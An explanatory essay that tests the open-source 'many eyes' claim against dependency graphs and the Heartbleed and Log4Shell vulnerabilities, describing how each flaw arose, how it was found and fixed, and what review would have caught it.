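# Heartbleed, Log4Shell, xz and the many-eyes claim: why open-source infrastructure goes unexamined as a whole

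## What does the many-eyes claim say, and what is a dependency ecosystem?

Open-source software has source code, the text that programmers write, that anyone may read, change and reuse. The many-eyes claim, also called Linus's law, holds that when enough people look at open code, they find its bugs quickly. People often stretch this to mean that public code is safe because many people can read it. Three failures in code that anyone could have read give reason to doubt that broader claim. Heartbleed (2014) was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Log4Shell (2021) was a flaw in Log4j, a logging package for the Java language. In the xz backdoor (2024), an attacker hid code in a compression package, giving themselves access to the systems running it.

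How the failures bear on the many-eyes claim depends on its exact wording and on what counts as "the code" when strangers wrote most of a program.

### One small program and everything it installs

Suppose a program has a few lines of Python that show one web page. Its author does not want to write the code that communicates with web browsers, so the program uses Flask, a popular tool for building websites. Flask is a package, a unit of reusable software that somebody publishes for others to install. It is also a dependency, meaning a package that the program needs. It is a direct dependency because the author names it in the program's list of requirements, where it is the only entry.

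The author then runs an installer, which fetches Flask from a registry, a public service that hosts packages. Python's registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm and Java's is Maven Central. The installer also fetches the packages Flask needs. Flask's *Installation* page lists Werkzeug (the interface between Python programs and web servers), Jinja (which fills in page templates), MarkupSafe (which comes with Jinja and makes text from untrusted users harmless before it reaches the page), ItsDangerous (which signs data such as the session cookie) and Click (for command-line tools). A newer copy of the page, *Installation* (2025), adds Blinker, which lets parts of a program signal to one another.

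So declaring one package, Flask, has installed seven. The other six are transitive dependencies, which are installed because another package needs them. A dependency graph shows which packages need which others. In this one, Flask needs Jinja, which needs MarkupSafe.

Each package has at least one maintainer, who can accept changes and publish releases. The author of the web page has probably never met any of them. Russ Cox (2019), in *Our Software Dependency Problem*, describes adding a package as handing the work of writing, testing and maintaining code to someone on the internet, often a stranger. Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language, accepts code reuse but complains that programmers rarely examine it. *Free as in tribbles* (2026) describes a transitive dependency as a few dozen lines of someone else's code "that you will never open". For Flask, a few dozen is far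 too low. The Debian source package that contains Flask's *Installation* file holds 10,090 lines of Python, and it is one of seven packages.

A maintainer publishes a release archive, the file of code for one release, which can differ from the public repository where the developers record their changes. The difference is often harmless. Cox (2025), in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, gives the example of SQLite, a database library whose developers work in more than a hundred C files and publish one file of 200,000 lines that a script builds from them. But someone who has read the repository has not quite read what users install, and the xz attacker exploited this. Cox recounts that the lines that triggered the attack were in the release archive but not in the repository.

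The seven packages depend on Python itself and the operating system. On Linux the operating system is usually a distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, which volunteers and companies assemble from thousands of separately maintained packages. Distributions have their own maintainers, who repackage other people's work. Debian, for example, offers Flask as a Debian package, so the author could install it from there without using PyPI. Many distributions discourage packages from including private copies of their dependencies. LWN, a Linux news site, explains that this is because a flaw is easier to fix in a single shared package. But until someone notices the flaw, every program that uses the shared copy has it.

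Seven packages is very few. According to Cox's 2025 article, the kubelet, a low-level utility in the Kubernetes system for running programs across many machines, depends on 1,581 packages from 137 modules and takes 3,289 commands to build. A module is a bundle of Go packages that its developers release together. Cox calls the kubelet fairly small.

The graph is also very lopsided. In January 2019, almost a thousand npm packages depended directly on escape-string-regexp, which is eight lines long. About 30% of npm's 750,000 packages, or roughly 225,000, depended on it at least indirectly. Developers often learn about such packages by accident. In March 2016, the developer of left-pad, another eight-line function, deleted it from npm, and builds failed for most users of Node.js, the system for running JavaScript outside the browser. Many of them found out only then that popular projects such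 as React depended on it.

### What Raymond wrote

The many-eyes claim comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), an essay that Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, first presented in May 1997. The essay contrasts two ways of building software. In the cathedral, a small group works in private and releases rarely. In the bazaar, which Raymond took from Linus Torvalds's work on the Linux kernel, developers release early and constantly to a crowd of users.

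Nearly everyone quotes the short form, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," from the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. Raymond offered it as the informal version of a longer rule. Given a large enough base of beta-testers (people who run unfinished versions and report what breaks) and co-developers, someone will characterise almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to someone. The long form has "almost every" where the short form has "all", and it separates the people who run the program from those who work on its code. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a bug is usually not the one who understands it, and he thought finding it was harder.

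Raymond attributes this to many people running the software. More users stress a program in more ways, and each brings slightly different habits and tools, so a given bug is more likely to be easy for somebody. Raymond (2002) gives the details in a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* dated September 2000 and kept in the later edition. A tester sees a symptom and traces it back towards the faulty line. A complicated bug has many symptoms and many paths back, some far easier than others, and nobody can tell in advance which are easy. Many people tracing in parallel will therefore find the fault sooner than a few better programmers who try the paths one after another.

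As far as I can tell, every step in this account depends on a symptom, and Raymond's evidence has the same limit. He argued that if the law were false, Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, whereas it ran for months or years without stopping. That is decent evidence about crashes but very weak evidence about security flaws, because a program can run perfectly for years for everyone except the one person who sends it a particular strange input, and so nobody files a bug report.

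A Microsoft employee made a related point in *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"*, a post from the Windows Vista beta period. He observed that the long version of the rule does not mention visual inspection and is not specific to open source, so the million or so beta users of a Windows XP update also count as eyeballs. Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in this reading, but it is a fair reading of the text.

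### How it became a claim about security

Raymond and others later promoted the many-eyes claim as a claim about security. The interview *Eric Raymond* (Nadeau, 1999) quotes him arguing from cryptography, where researchers do not trust a secret algorithm because their peers have not reviewed it. "How can you audit a program that you can't analyze?" he asked.

A year later, after reports of a back door in Microsoft's web server software, Raymond went much further. In *Microsoft — Designed for Insecurity*, Raymond (2000) argued that nothing similar could happen to Apache, the leading open-source web server. Tens of thousands of webmasters had its source code, and many looked through the changes in each release. A back door would be unlikely to last "even four *days*", so nobody competent would try to plant one. He extended the prediction to Linux, Perl and the rest of the internet's open-source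 core.

Three days later one of the people behind the Microsoft report had retracted it, and Raymond (2000), in *Designed for Insecurity — reprised*, acknowledged that the case was now uncertain but held to the general argument. He had also limited that argument in a way his readers tend to overlook, because he thought back doors stand out in source code "unlike some other kinds of security bugs". Even so, this claim differs from the 1997 one because it relies on people reading changes to find a flaw that has no symptoms and that somebody is trying to hide.

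Companies then promoted the idea. The Microsoft post quotes a paper that Red Hat, a Linux vendor, commissioned from the security firm TruSecure. The paper explains the security of open source by "many eyeballs", the theory that a system is more secure when you can inspect its code. The post responds that being able to inspect code does not mean anyone inspects it.

### Four conditions

For the security version to hold, four things have to be true.

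1. **Reading.** Someone competent reads the code.
2. **Recognition.** The reader can recognise the flaw.
3. **Combination.** What separate readers know comes together across package boundaries.
4. **Good faith.** The reviewers are trying to protect users.

Defenders of the claim usually accept that it depends on people reading the code and recognizing the bugs in it. Soon after Heartbleed, Meshed Insights' *Heartbleed and lessons learned* (2014) argued that Raymond's idea still holds, but that for it to work the many eyes have to "both be looking and to understand what they see".

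Combinations of packages get less attention, and Raymond's explanation of how open-source projects can absorb many contributors shows why that is a problem. Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing software projects, had argued that adding programmers to a late project delays it further, because N people form N(N−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Raymond replied that the outer contributors to an open-source project hardly talk to each other. Their reports and changes all pass through a core, typically of one to three developers, who see everything. That works inside one project, but no core oversees Flask, Jinja, MarkupSafe and the others together. Seven packages make 21 pairs, and the kubelet's 137 modules make 9,316. Most of those pairs will never interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. Raymond also accepted Brooks's observation that bugs cluster at the interfaces between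 code written by different people, and a dependency graph maps such interfaces.

The Apache argument assumes good faith within the project, with the attacker outside and the defenders inside, reading the code. It doesn't cover an attacker who joins the one to three people in the core.

### How much do more readers help?

If n people read a piece of code that has one flaw, and each has a chance p of seeing it, independently of the others, then one reader misses it with probability 1−p and all of them miss it with probability (1−p)^n. If each reader catches one such flaw in twenty (p = 0.05), the chance that everyone misses it is 0.90 with 2 readers and 0.08 with 50. Better than even odds of finding the flaw require 14 readers, and reducing the chance of missing it to below one in a hundred requires 90.

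This is the many-eyes claim in its strongest form, and with these numbers it is a good claim. In the table, the number of readers stays at 50 and the other assumptions change.

| Fifty readers, when... | Chance that the flaw survives |
| --- | --- |
| each has p = 0.05, independently | 0.08 |
| each has p = 0.001, independently | 0.95 |
| each has p = 0.05, but all make the same mistakes | 0.95 |
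| the flaw consists of two facts in two packages, and nobody compares notes | 0.88 |
| the same two facts, and everybody compares notes | 0.15 |

If all fifty have the same training and the same blind spots, they amount to one reader, and the chance of a miss stays at 0.95. Raymond thought the effect worked "precisely because of this variation" between users. In the last two rows, every reader looks at both packages and has a 0.05 chance of noticing each fact. A reader working alone must notice both, which happens one time in 400. If the fifty pool what they noticed, the group very likely has both facts. I am assuming, generously, that someone then realises the facts belong together.

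The reading condition concerns n, the number of people who read the code, which has little to do with how many use it. Good faith is harder to fit in, because a reader working for the attacker adds nothing to n, and the attacker can also design the flaw to make p as small as possible for everyone else.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, used nearly the same formula for testing. In Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, the chance that a given bug survives t random tests is e^(−Et), where E measures how easy the bug is to hit. (The two formulas are identical if E = −ln(1−p) and each reader counts as one test.) But real software has many bugs, some of them very hard to hit, and testers find the easy ones first. Anderson and two colleagues had shown that the total failure rate then falls only as K/t, where K is a constant for the initial quality of the code, so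 doubling the testing halves the failure rate. The exponential improvement that makes fifty readers look so effective therefore applies to one bug at a time, and the software as a whole improves much more slowly.

Anderson's main result is that, under assumptions that include independent bugs, random discovery and immediate fixes, opening the code helps attackers find flaws exactly as much as it helps defenders, so open and closed systems end up equally secure. He did not believe that real systems meet these assumptions, and he argued that any advantage of openness has to come from the ways a particular system departs from them.

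Damien Challet and Yann Le Du, then at Oxford, made a similar simplification about structure when they modelled bug-finding in open and closed projects. *Open wide*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, reports that they treated a program as a number of independent parts. That is reasonable for studying how fast users report bugs, but it leaves out any flaw that exists only between parts. There is a separate, empirical dispute about whether adding real reviewers helps as much as the formula suggests. Robert Glass, a software engineer, argued that the gains shrink sharply after the first few.

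Component review means examining one package, or one change, by itself. Review of the whole means examining how packages behave once they are combined, built and running together. In the web page example, a reader of MarkupSafe can check that it makes dangerous text harmless, and a reader of Jinja can check that Jinja calls MarkupSafe at the right moments. Neither can tell whether this particular program marks some user text as already safe, in which case Jinja prints it unchanged, or whether the installed release matches the repository they read. Those questions are left to whoever combined the seven packages, and that person chose only one of the seven.

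## How did Heartbleed stay in OpenSSL for two years?

OpenSSL encrypts network traffic for other programs. When a browser opens an address that starts with "https", it and the website encrypt what they exchange using a protocol called TLS (formerly SSL). In 2014 websites often used OpenSSL for this, because the popular web servers Apache and Nginx depended on it. Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read pieces of such a server's memory through a feature that most websites didn't need.

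### The missing length check

That feature is the heartbeat, a short message that one end of a connection sends to check that the other is still there. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, describes a request as one byte for the message type, two bytes for the stated length of the payload, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver sends the same payload back with its own padding.

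Suppose a client sends a one-byte payload, the letter A, and declares its length correctly. The message is 1 + 2 + 1 + 16 = 20 bytes long, and the server returns the A. Now suppose the client sends another 20-byte message with the same payload but declares a payload length of 64,000 bytes. A vulnerable server used that number without checking it and copied 64,000 bytes into its reply, starting from where it had stored the A in memory. The first byte was the A and the next 16 were the client's own padding. The other 63,983 were whatever lay next in memory, which could include another user's password or part of the server's private key, the secret that proves its identity and protects its traffic. An attacker could not choose what came back but could repeat the request as often as they liked.

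A slide in *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed* (Ericson, 2026) shows how the fix compares the size a message should have with the size that arrived. The server adds 1, 2, the declared length and 16, and silently drops the message if the total is larger than the number of bytes received. The request with the correct length adds up to 20 and 20 bytes arrived, so the server answers. The one with the false length adds up to 64,019, so the server drops it.

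### Who wrote it and who checked it

Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Münster and a co-author of the heartbeat specification, wrote the code. Deutsche Telekom, where he later worked, published his account without his name as *heartbleed developer talks about the error in openssl programm*. In it, he explains that he failed to check that the length held a realistic value, and that the OpenSSL developer who reviewed the change missed this too. Grubb's *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately* identifies the reviewer as Stephen Henson, based on the project's logs. Henson added the code to OpenSSL on 31 December 2011, and it was released in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. The next six releases still had the flaw.

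Few people were better qualified to review the code than Henson, one of a core team of four, but he had a lot of other work to do. The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) put the library at 429,699 lines of code. According to James Walden's *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), the project also had almost 1,500 unresolved issues by then. Walden counts two main developers and nobody full-time. Others count one full-time developer, Henson, who had no other job and lived mostly on contract work.

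The OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the project, received about $2,000 a year in donations but earned far more by selling support and consulting. Staff time was an even tighter limit than money, since at the time of the disclosure the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody qualified was free to work on. Customers mostly paid for particular features, and hardly any paid for someone to reread existing code. After the disclosure, the foundation received about $9,000 in donations, mostly from individuals, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Its president, Steve Marquess, wanted enough for half a dozen full-time staff.

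### Two discoveries in twelve days

Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, two years and a week after OpenSSL released the code containing it. Google patched its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the flaw independently. OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April, after learning that a second group had found it.

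In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014), David Wheeler relays reports that Mehta's team at Google was reviewing source code, while Codenomicon was trying out a new extension to its fuzzer, a tool that automatically feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for failures. Google's discovery therefore fits the many-eyes claim, although it took two years. Codenomicon's doesn't clearly fit, because a fuzzer that sends messages to a running server doesn't need the server's source code.

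### How many sites were exposed

Nobody scanned the web for Heartbleed before its disclosure, so Durumeric and colleagues had to infer how many of the million most popular websites had been vulnerable.

The upper bound comes from the first scan, two days after the disclosure. About 60% of the sites with encryption supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. If all of these started out vulnerable, they made up about 55% of sites with encryption. The lower bound uses support for newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL first supported in the same release as heartbeats. Just under 33% of sites in an earlier survey supported those versions, and about 73% of these ran affected server software, which gives 24%.

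Between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites were exposed, including at least 44 of the top 100. Operators could not turn off heartbeats in a settings file, so they had to install a fixed version or rebuild OpenSSL without the feature. Researchers also found vulnerable printers, firewalls, security cameras and a point-of-sale system for pizza shops, whose owners had probably never heard of OpenSSL.

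Within 48 hours of the disclosure, none of the top 100 sites was still vulnerable, but 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were. Almost two months after the disclosure, 3% still were. Patching stopped further leaks, but a site whose private key had already leaked also needed a new key and a new certificate (the document that ties a site's name to its key). Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement pointless.

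These counts are probably somewhat low. The team's scanner recorded a site as safe when the test timed out, so it missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable machines.

Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks before the disclosure. After it, they saw attempts from almost 700 sources, the first within a day. The recordings make widespread earlier scanning unlikely, but they can't rule out a few targeted attacks elsewhere. Some later attacks succeeded. Wheeler cites a breach at Community Health Systems, an American hospital company, that began with Heartbleed and exposed data on an estimated 4.5 million patients.

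### Why the tools missed it

Reading past the end of a block of memory is one of the best-known mistakes in C, the language most of OpenSSL is written in, and many tools look for it. Wheeler's analysis explains why each kind of tool missed Heartbleed.

Static analysers examine code without running it. John Regehr, a computer scientist, took a programming class through the 151 defects that one of them, Coverity, had reported in OpenSSL, and Heartbleed was not among them. Synopsys' *detecting heartbleed with static analysis* describes a new rule that Coverity's developers then wrote to catch it. Wheeler blames OpenSSL's complexity, because static analysers take shortcuts to finish in reasonable time and the code passed data through more layers of indirection than those shortcuts could follow. He found one tool of the period, CQual++, that reportedly detected the flaw in its normal configuration.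 The report came from an anonymous user at a government laboratory, who also said the tool was difficult to run.

Ordinary tests missed the bug because every heartbeat request that stated its length correctly worked. Most developers test that correct input gives correct output, since users complain when it doesn't. Measuring test coverage would not have helped either, because the fault was a missing length check and coverage only measures whether existing code runs.

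Fuzzers do send bad input, but they usually detect a fault by noticing a crash. Reading past the end of a block of memory usually doesn't crash a program, though writing past it often does. The server would have answered the fuzzer's malformed heartbeat with 64,000 bytes of its own memory and kept running, so the fuzzer would have reported no fault. To catch this, a tester has to add a tool that turns a bad read into a crash, such as AddressSanitizer, which came out in 2012. In 2015 Hanno Boeck, a security researcher, combined it with the fuzzer afl and found Heartbleed in six hours on modest hardware.

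Boeck knew what he was looking for when he found Heartbleed with afl, so his result does not show that anybody could have found the flaw in an afternoon. He also pointed out that afl had improved a great deal since 2014 and would probably not have found Heartbleed easily then. Michal Zalewski, who wrote afl, was wary of the result. In a mailing-list message quoted in Wheeler's *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* (2015), he wrote that he tried to be sceptical when other projects made such claims and that it was only fair to treat his own the same way.

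The method on Wheeler's list that takes the least effort mostly avoids this hindsight problem. Testers deliberately send input that breaks each rule of the specification, including a length value that is too large, and check that the program rejects it. They can do this without knowing about the bug, as long as they have a copy of the specification and the patience to work through it.

### What changed afterwards

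OpenSSL got money and people quickly after Heartbleed. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation started in response, paid for two full-time developers, and donations paid for two more. By December 2014 the project had fifteen members. Starting in July 2014, it also required a core team member to review and approve every change.

Walden compared the project before and after. The monthly figures come from a statistical model that estimates the jump at April 2014.

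| Measure | Before Heartbleed | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the code per month | 46 | 169 |
| Different authors per month | 7 | 21 |
| Unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) | 42 | 152 |
| Reported security flaws per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, then 7 in 2017–2019 |

The project also deleted obsolete code, reformatted the rest and, in May 2014, started mentioning Coverity in its records of changes again, after a gap of more than five years. (Acting on those reports sooner would not have caught Heartbleed, but it would have fixed other things.)

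Some of the growth in authors may reflect a change in how patches were credited, because core members had often added outsiders' patches under their own names. Walden's data also cover only one project, with nothing to compare it to. Its funding, staff, rules and publicity all changed at about the same time, so the data cannot separate their effects.

OpenSSL fixed 91 security flaws between 2014 and 2016, and only five of them were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already in the public code, some of them for many years, before people went looking for them. The count then fell to about seven a year, which is also the average for the four years before Heartbleed. The project was neglected in the earlier period and much healthier in the later one, so Walden concludes that a low count may only mean that few people are searching.

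### Were the eyes looking?

In the week of the disclosure, The Register wrote that perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson had studied this code before millions of people relied on it. The usual reply is that the many-eyes claim was never tested. Bruce Schneier (2014) wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and no one took the time to review the code after its release. Seggelmann similarly told Grubb that the more people look at such software, the better.

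The 86 old flaws support this reply, since more attention did turn up more bugs. But "no one" is too strong. Outsiders had been finding flaws in OpenSSL for years, and finding this one would have made a security researcher's reputation. Nobody knows how many of them read the heartbeat code and missed the bug, because reading leaves no record. If defenders treat every missed bug as proof that too few people were looking, the many-eyes claim can't be wrong, but nobody can use it to judge whether a given package is safe.

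The reply understates the problem for Raymond's original version of the claim, which counted users as well as developers. OpenSSL had an enormous number of users, but those who weren't exploiting Heartbleed saw no symptom they could report.

Of the four conditions in the previous section, reading clearly failed. Heartbleed therefore refutes the popular claim that code is safe because many people *can* read it. Recognition also failed at least once, when Henson reviewed the change and didn't notice that a check was missing. A single mistake by an overworked reviewer is weak evidence about how hard the flaw was to see, and Mehta's team did see it in the source. A second reviewer, which OpenSSL made mandatory in 2017, might or might not have caught it.

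The other two conditions had little to do with it. Seggelmann denied planting the bug, and nobody has produced evidence that he did. As for combination, the message format, the copying and the missing comparison were all in one package, so a reader could have found the fault without knowing anything about Apache, Nginx or other software that used OpenSSL.

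## How did Log4Shell arise from features that each worked as designed?

Unlike the Heartbleed mistake, which was contained in one package, Log4Shell spanned several. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, attributes it to a "combination of intentionally designed features" in three building blocks, of which only Log4j was Apache's own. The other two were LDAP, a protocol for querying directories, and JNDI, the part of the Java platform that programs use to query them.

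Together, these features let an outsider run code on someone else's server by getting it to log a short piece of text. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated the flaw's severity 10.0, the highest possible score, because the attack was simple and needed neither an account nor any action by a user.

### From a username to someone else's code

A logging library keeps a record of what a program does. The program passes it a message, such as "login failed for user X", and the library adds the time, formats the line and writes it to a file. When something breaks, the operators read the log to find out why, so they want it to include text from outside the program, such as the username somebody typed.

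Log4j also replaced any lookup in a message, a short expression in a special notation, with the value it referred to. The Apache Software Foundation's *Only allow lookups in message, not in parameters*, a user's request in Log4j's issue tracker, gives a harmless example. Someone registers under the name `${java:os}`, and the programmer wants the log to show that name exactly as typed. Log4j instead writes "Mac OS X 10.16, architecture: x86_64-64", because it treats the name as an instruction to report the machine's operating system.

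Another lookup used JNDI, the Java Naming and Directory Interface, through which a Java program requests an object by name from a directory. The name can be a full address that includes the directory's server. The directory can return either the object itself or a reference, which describes how to build the object and where to download the code that builds it.

The attack combined these features:

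1. An outsider types text containing a JNDI lookup into a form, and the lookup names a server that the outsider controls.
2. The application passes the text to Log4j, as it would any other text worth recording.
3. Log4j finds the lookup and passes the name to JNDI.
4. JNDI contacts the outsider's server, which replies with a reference.
5. Java downloads the code that the reference points to and runs it.

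The outsider's code then runs inside the application and can do whatever the application can do.

### What each project's reviewers could see

| Code | What it did | What its readers could see | What they had to learn elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The application | Logged text from outside | Outsiders wrote some of the text | Log4j acted on the text as well as recording it |
| Log4j | Expanded lookups in messages and passed names to JNDI | A message could trigger a JNDI request | JNDI could load code from the server in the name |
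| JNDI | Asked the named server and followed its references | Whoever chose the name chose the code | A logging library took names from its messages |

Nobody who examined only one of these features would have seen the whole chain. Application developers could reasonably assume that any text was safe to log, and JNDI's designers could reasonably expect programs to look up names that their own operators had chosen.

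People who read Log4j's code had less excuse, because two of the features involved were in that package. They could also be expected to know that log messages contain text from strangers, since recording such text is a large part of what a logger is for.

### A request for a convenience in 2013

In July 2013, Woonsan Ko asked Log4j's mailing list about using JNDI to decide where log entries should go (*Lookup support for JNDI resources*, 2013). Ralph Goers, one of the maintainers, replied on 17 July that "This should be easy to do" and invited a patch. Ko supplied one. The Log4j team reviewed it and added it to the code on 18 July, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

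In the feature request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, Ko explained that the aim was a separate log file for each web application and that JNDI lookups "in the configuration" would be convenient. Server operators write the configuration, so they would have chosen the names that JNDI looked up. But Log4j also expanded lookups in log messages, so the new JNDI lookup worked there too.

A reviewer who checked the patch against the request would have seen a small feature for administrators. The danger came from how the patch interacted with the message-handling code, so a review of the patch alone could miss it, even though both were in the same package.

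Users noticed that Log4j was interpreting their text. In *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely, compatibility issues with other libraries like Camel*, Moritz Löser reported that Log4j mistook text logged by another package, Apache Camel, for a date lookup and produced an error when it tried to fill in the date. Löser complained that nobody knew which strings Log4j would interpret, and thought that lookups should probably be off by default. Apache gave the request critical priority and marked it as resolved in version 2.7. In *Add property to disable message pattern converter lookups*, Kozak later requested a single setting to turn message lookups off for a whole program. Version 2.10.0 added the setting but left message lookups on by default.

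This is close to how Raymond thought bugs get fixed. OpenSSL's users had no symptom of Heartbleed to report, but Log4j's users did notice a symptom, and one of them reported it and suggested the right remedy. However, Löser described it as a compatibility problem, which a setting could solve. Neither request addressed who might write the text that Log4j was interpreting.

### What was public by 2016

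In August 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Mirosh, then at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, showed at the Black Hat security conference that an attacker who controls the name in a JNDI lookup can run code on the machine that performs it. Their paper, *A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land*, generalized from malware that attacked Java programs running in web browsers.

Two details of Java made this possible. A program's author could configure JNDI to use a trusted server, but a full address in the lookup name overrode that choice. Java restricted the loading of remote code in one layer of JNDI, but the layer that decoded references allowed it, and no setting at the time could turn this off.

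The finding was publicly known. The trade publication eWeek reported it within days in *HPE Warns of JNDI Java Injection Flaws* (2016), and the Cyber Safety Review Board also lists related research from 2015, 2017 and 2019.

Three facts were public years before anyone reported the flaw: Log4j had a JNDI lookup, it expanded lookups in logged text, and an attacker who chose a JNDI name could run code. In the earlier calculation, fifty readers who did not compare notes found a flaw split across two packages only 12% of the time. The chance of finding Log4j's flaw was probably lower, because few people knew about both JNDI attacks and Log4j's code.

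The Board does not explain why the 2016 research did not reach Log4j, but some obstacles are easy to see. Muñoz and Mirosh's examples included EclipseLink, which stores Java objects in databases, Spring Security, which handles logins, and Apache's directory server. Someone looking for more would probably have tried other software that deals with directories or logins before trying a logger. Anyone who searched Log4j's code for JNDI would have found Ko's plugin, which had an innocent purpose.

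To notice the danger, Log4j's maintainers would have had to follow security research on Java and connect it with a patch from three years earlier. They were volunteers, and the researchers addressed their recommendations to companies and penetration testers (people companies pay to attack their systems). Someone could have listed every widely used package that called JNDI and checked where each one got its names, but nobody had the job of looking across packages.

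### Would one good review have caught it?

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry, to investigate major incidents, and Log4j was its first case. After consulting nearly 80 organisations and people, the board concluded that a focused review in 2013, by someone with enough experience of JNDI's security implications, could have identified the flaw. The volunteers who ran the project did not have the resources for such a review.

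Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive code audit might have. *apache head no programming tool would have caught log4j bug* reports that David Nalley, Apache's president, made a stronger claim to a US Senate committee. He said that no automated tool on the market would have found the flaw, and that it had survived seven years of contributors auditing the code because it came from a complex interaction of several systems.

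Apache has an obvious interest in this account, but the part about tools is plausible. A static analyser needs a rule that the code breaks, and here each part did what its developers intended. A fuzzer that sent random text would very rarely produce a valid JNDI lookup, and when it did, the result would be a failed network request that looked like any other. The part about the seven years is much weaker because, as with OpenSSL, nobody knows how many contributors read the relevant code with security in mind.

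The Board's conclusion has a different weakness, in that it relies on hindsight. The Board knew which feature to look at, whereas a reviewer in July 2013 would have had to work out the JNDI attack three years before it was presented at Black Hat. That was possible, since Java's official documentation already described how references work, but it is a lot to expect of someone reviewing a patch for log files.

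A reviewer could also have spotted the problem in Log4j alone, without knowing anything about JNDI, by asking who writes the log messages. Programmers had known for many years not to let a program treat a stranger's text as instructions. In SQL injection, the best-known case, a website passes a visitor's text to its database, which runs part of it as a command. Expanding lookups in log messages is the same kind of mistake, because the messages can include text from strangers.

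The feature was also nearly worthless. Kozak, in *Message lookups should be disabled by default*, proposed the change that became part of the first fix, and reported that searches of GitHub and Stack Overflow had found nobody using lookups in messages. (The public proposal gives confusing behaviour and wasted processor time as its reasons and leaves out security.)

Apache's phrase about intentionally designed features is therefore accurate but understates Log4j's fault. The basic problem was a design error in one package, which one good review of that package could have caught. The combination with JNDI made the error catastrophic. Without JNDI, an attacker might have learned the server's operating system or garbled its logs, but could not have run code this way. After August 2016, people also failed to combine what was known. Anyone who had read Löser's complaint alongside Muñoz and Mirosh's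 result would have had an urgent reason to change the default.

The Board adds that finding the flaw earlier in a published version would still have forced everyone to upgrade. That is true, but the number of programs to upgrade grew over time. Log4j 2 was not generally released until 2014, so a review in 2013 would have stopped the flaw while few programs depended on it.

### A fix developed in public

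On 24 November 2021, more than eight years after Ko's patch, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. So many people used Log4j that Apache thought it impractical to keep the flaw secret while they all prepared. Log4j's developers discussed the fix in public, added it to the code on 5 December and tagged a candidate release the next day.

On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thinks it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, worked out the flaw from the candidate release, but could not verify this. If so, outsiders took about three days to find the flaw from the fix, after missing it in the code for eight years. Apache brought its release forward to 10 December.

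More flaws followed.

| Log4j version | Flaw published | What the version fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Outsiders could run code through logged text |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Attackers could still do so in some non-default configurations |
| 2.17.0 | 18 December | Attackers could make a program stop responding |
| 2.17.1 | 28 December | Someone able to edit the logging configuration could run code |

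Version 2.15.0 turned message lookups off by default. Version 2.16.0 removed them, as Goers, the maintainer who had invited Ko's patch, had requested in *Remove support for Lookups in messages*. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* rates the flaw left in 2.15.0 at 9.0 for severity and dates it to the same 2013 test version that introduced the JNDI lookup. Apache credits researchers at Akamai and Trend Micro, and an anonymous third, with independently finding the flaw fixed in 2.17.0. As with OpenSSL after Heartbleed, old bugs turned up quickly once many people were looking.

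Alibaba, the engineer's employer, may have been punished over the report. From 22 December, Chinese and Western media reported that China's industry ministry had suspended a partnership with the company because it told the ministry about the flaw too late. The ministry had heard on 13 December, 19 days after Apache. The Board could not confirm the reason for the suspension, but it worried that such punishment would discourage other researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

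Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw attackers try to exploit the flaw 400 times per second. But by July 2022 the Board had learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, which somewhat surprised its members. They cautioned that victims rarely have to report attacks and that nobody keeps a central record. The amount of work that went into defence is clearer. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, equivalent to about sixteen people working full time for a year.

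### Repair from the bottom of the graph

Apache could publish a new Log4j in a day, but it could not update other people's programs and, like most open-source projects, did not know who its users were. Google (2021) used its Open Source Insights service, which maps dependencies between packages, to count the Maven Central packages that relied on vulnerable versions of Log4j.

Google's first count, on 16 December, found 35,863 affected packages, over 8% of the registry. It included packages that used only log4j-api, a companion to the main log4j-core package, because the official notice of the flaw listed both. After a correction limited the flaw to log4j-core, the total fell to just over 17,000 packages, or about 4%. The average flaw in a Maven package affects 2% of the registry, and the median is below 0.1%. Google counted a package if any one of its versions depended on the vulnerable code,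 so the count doesn't show how many programs an attacker could have reached.

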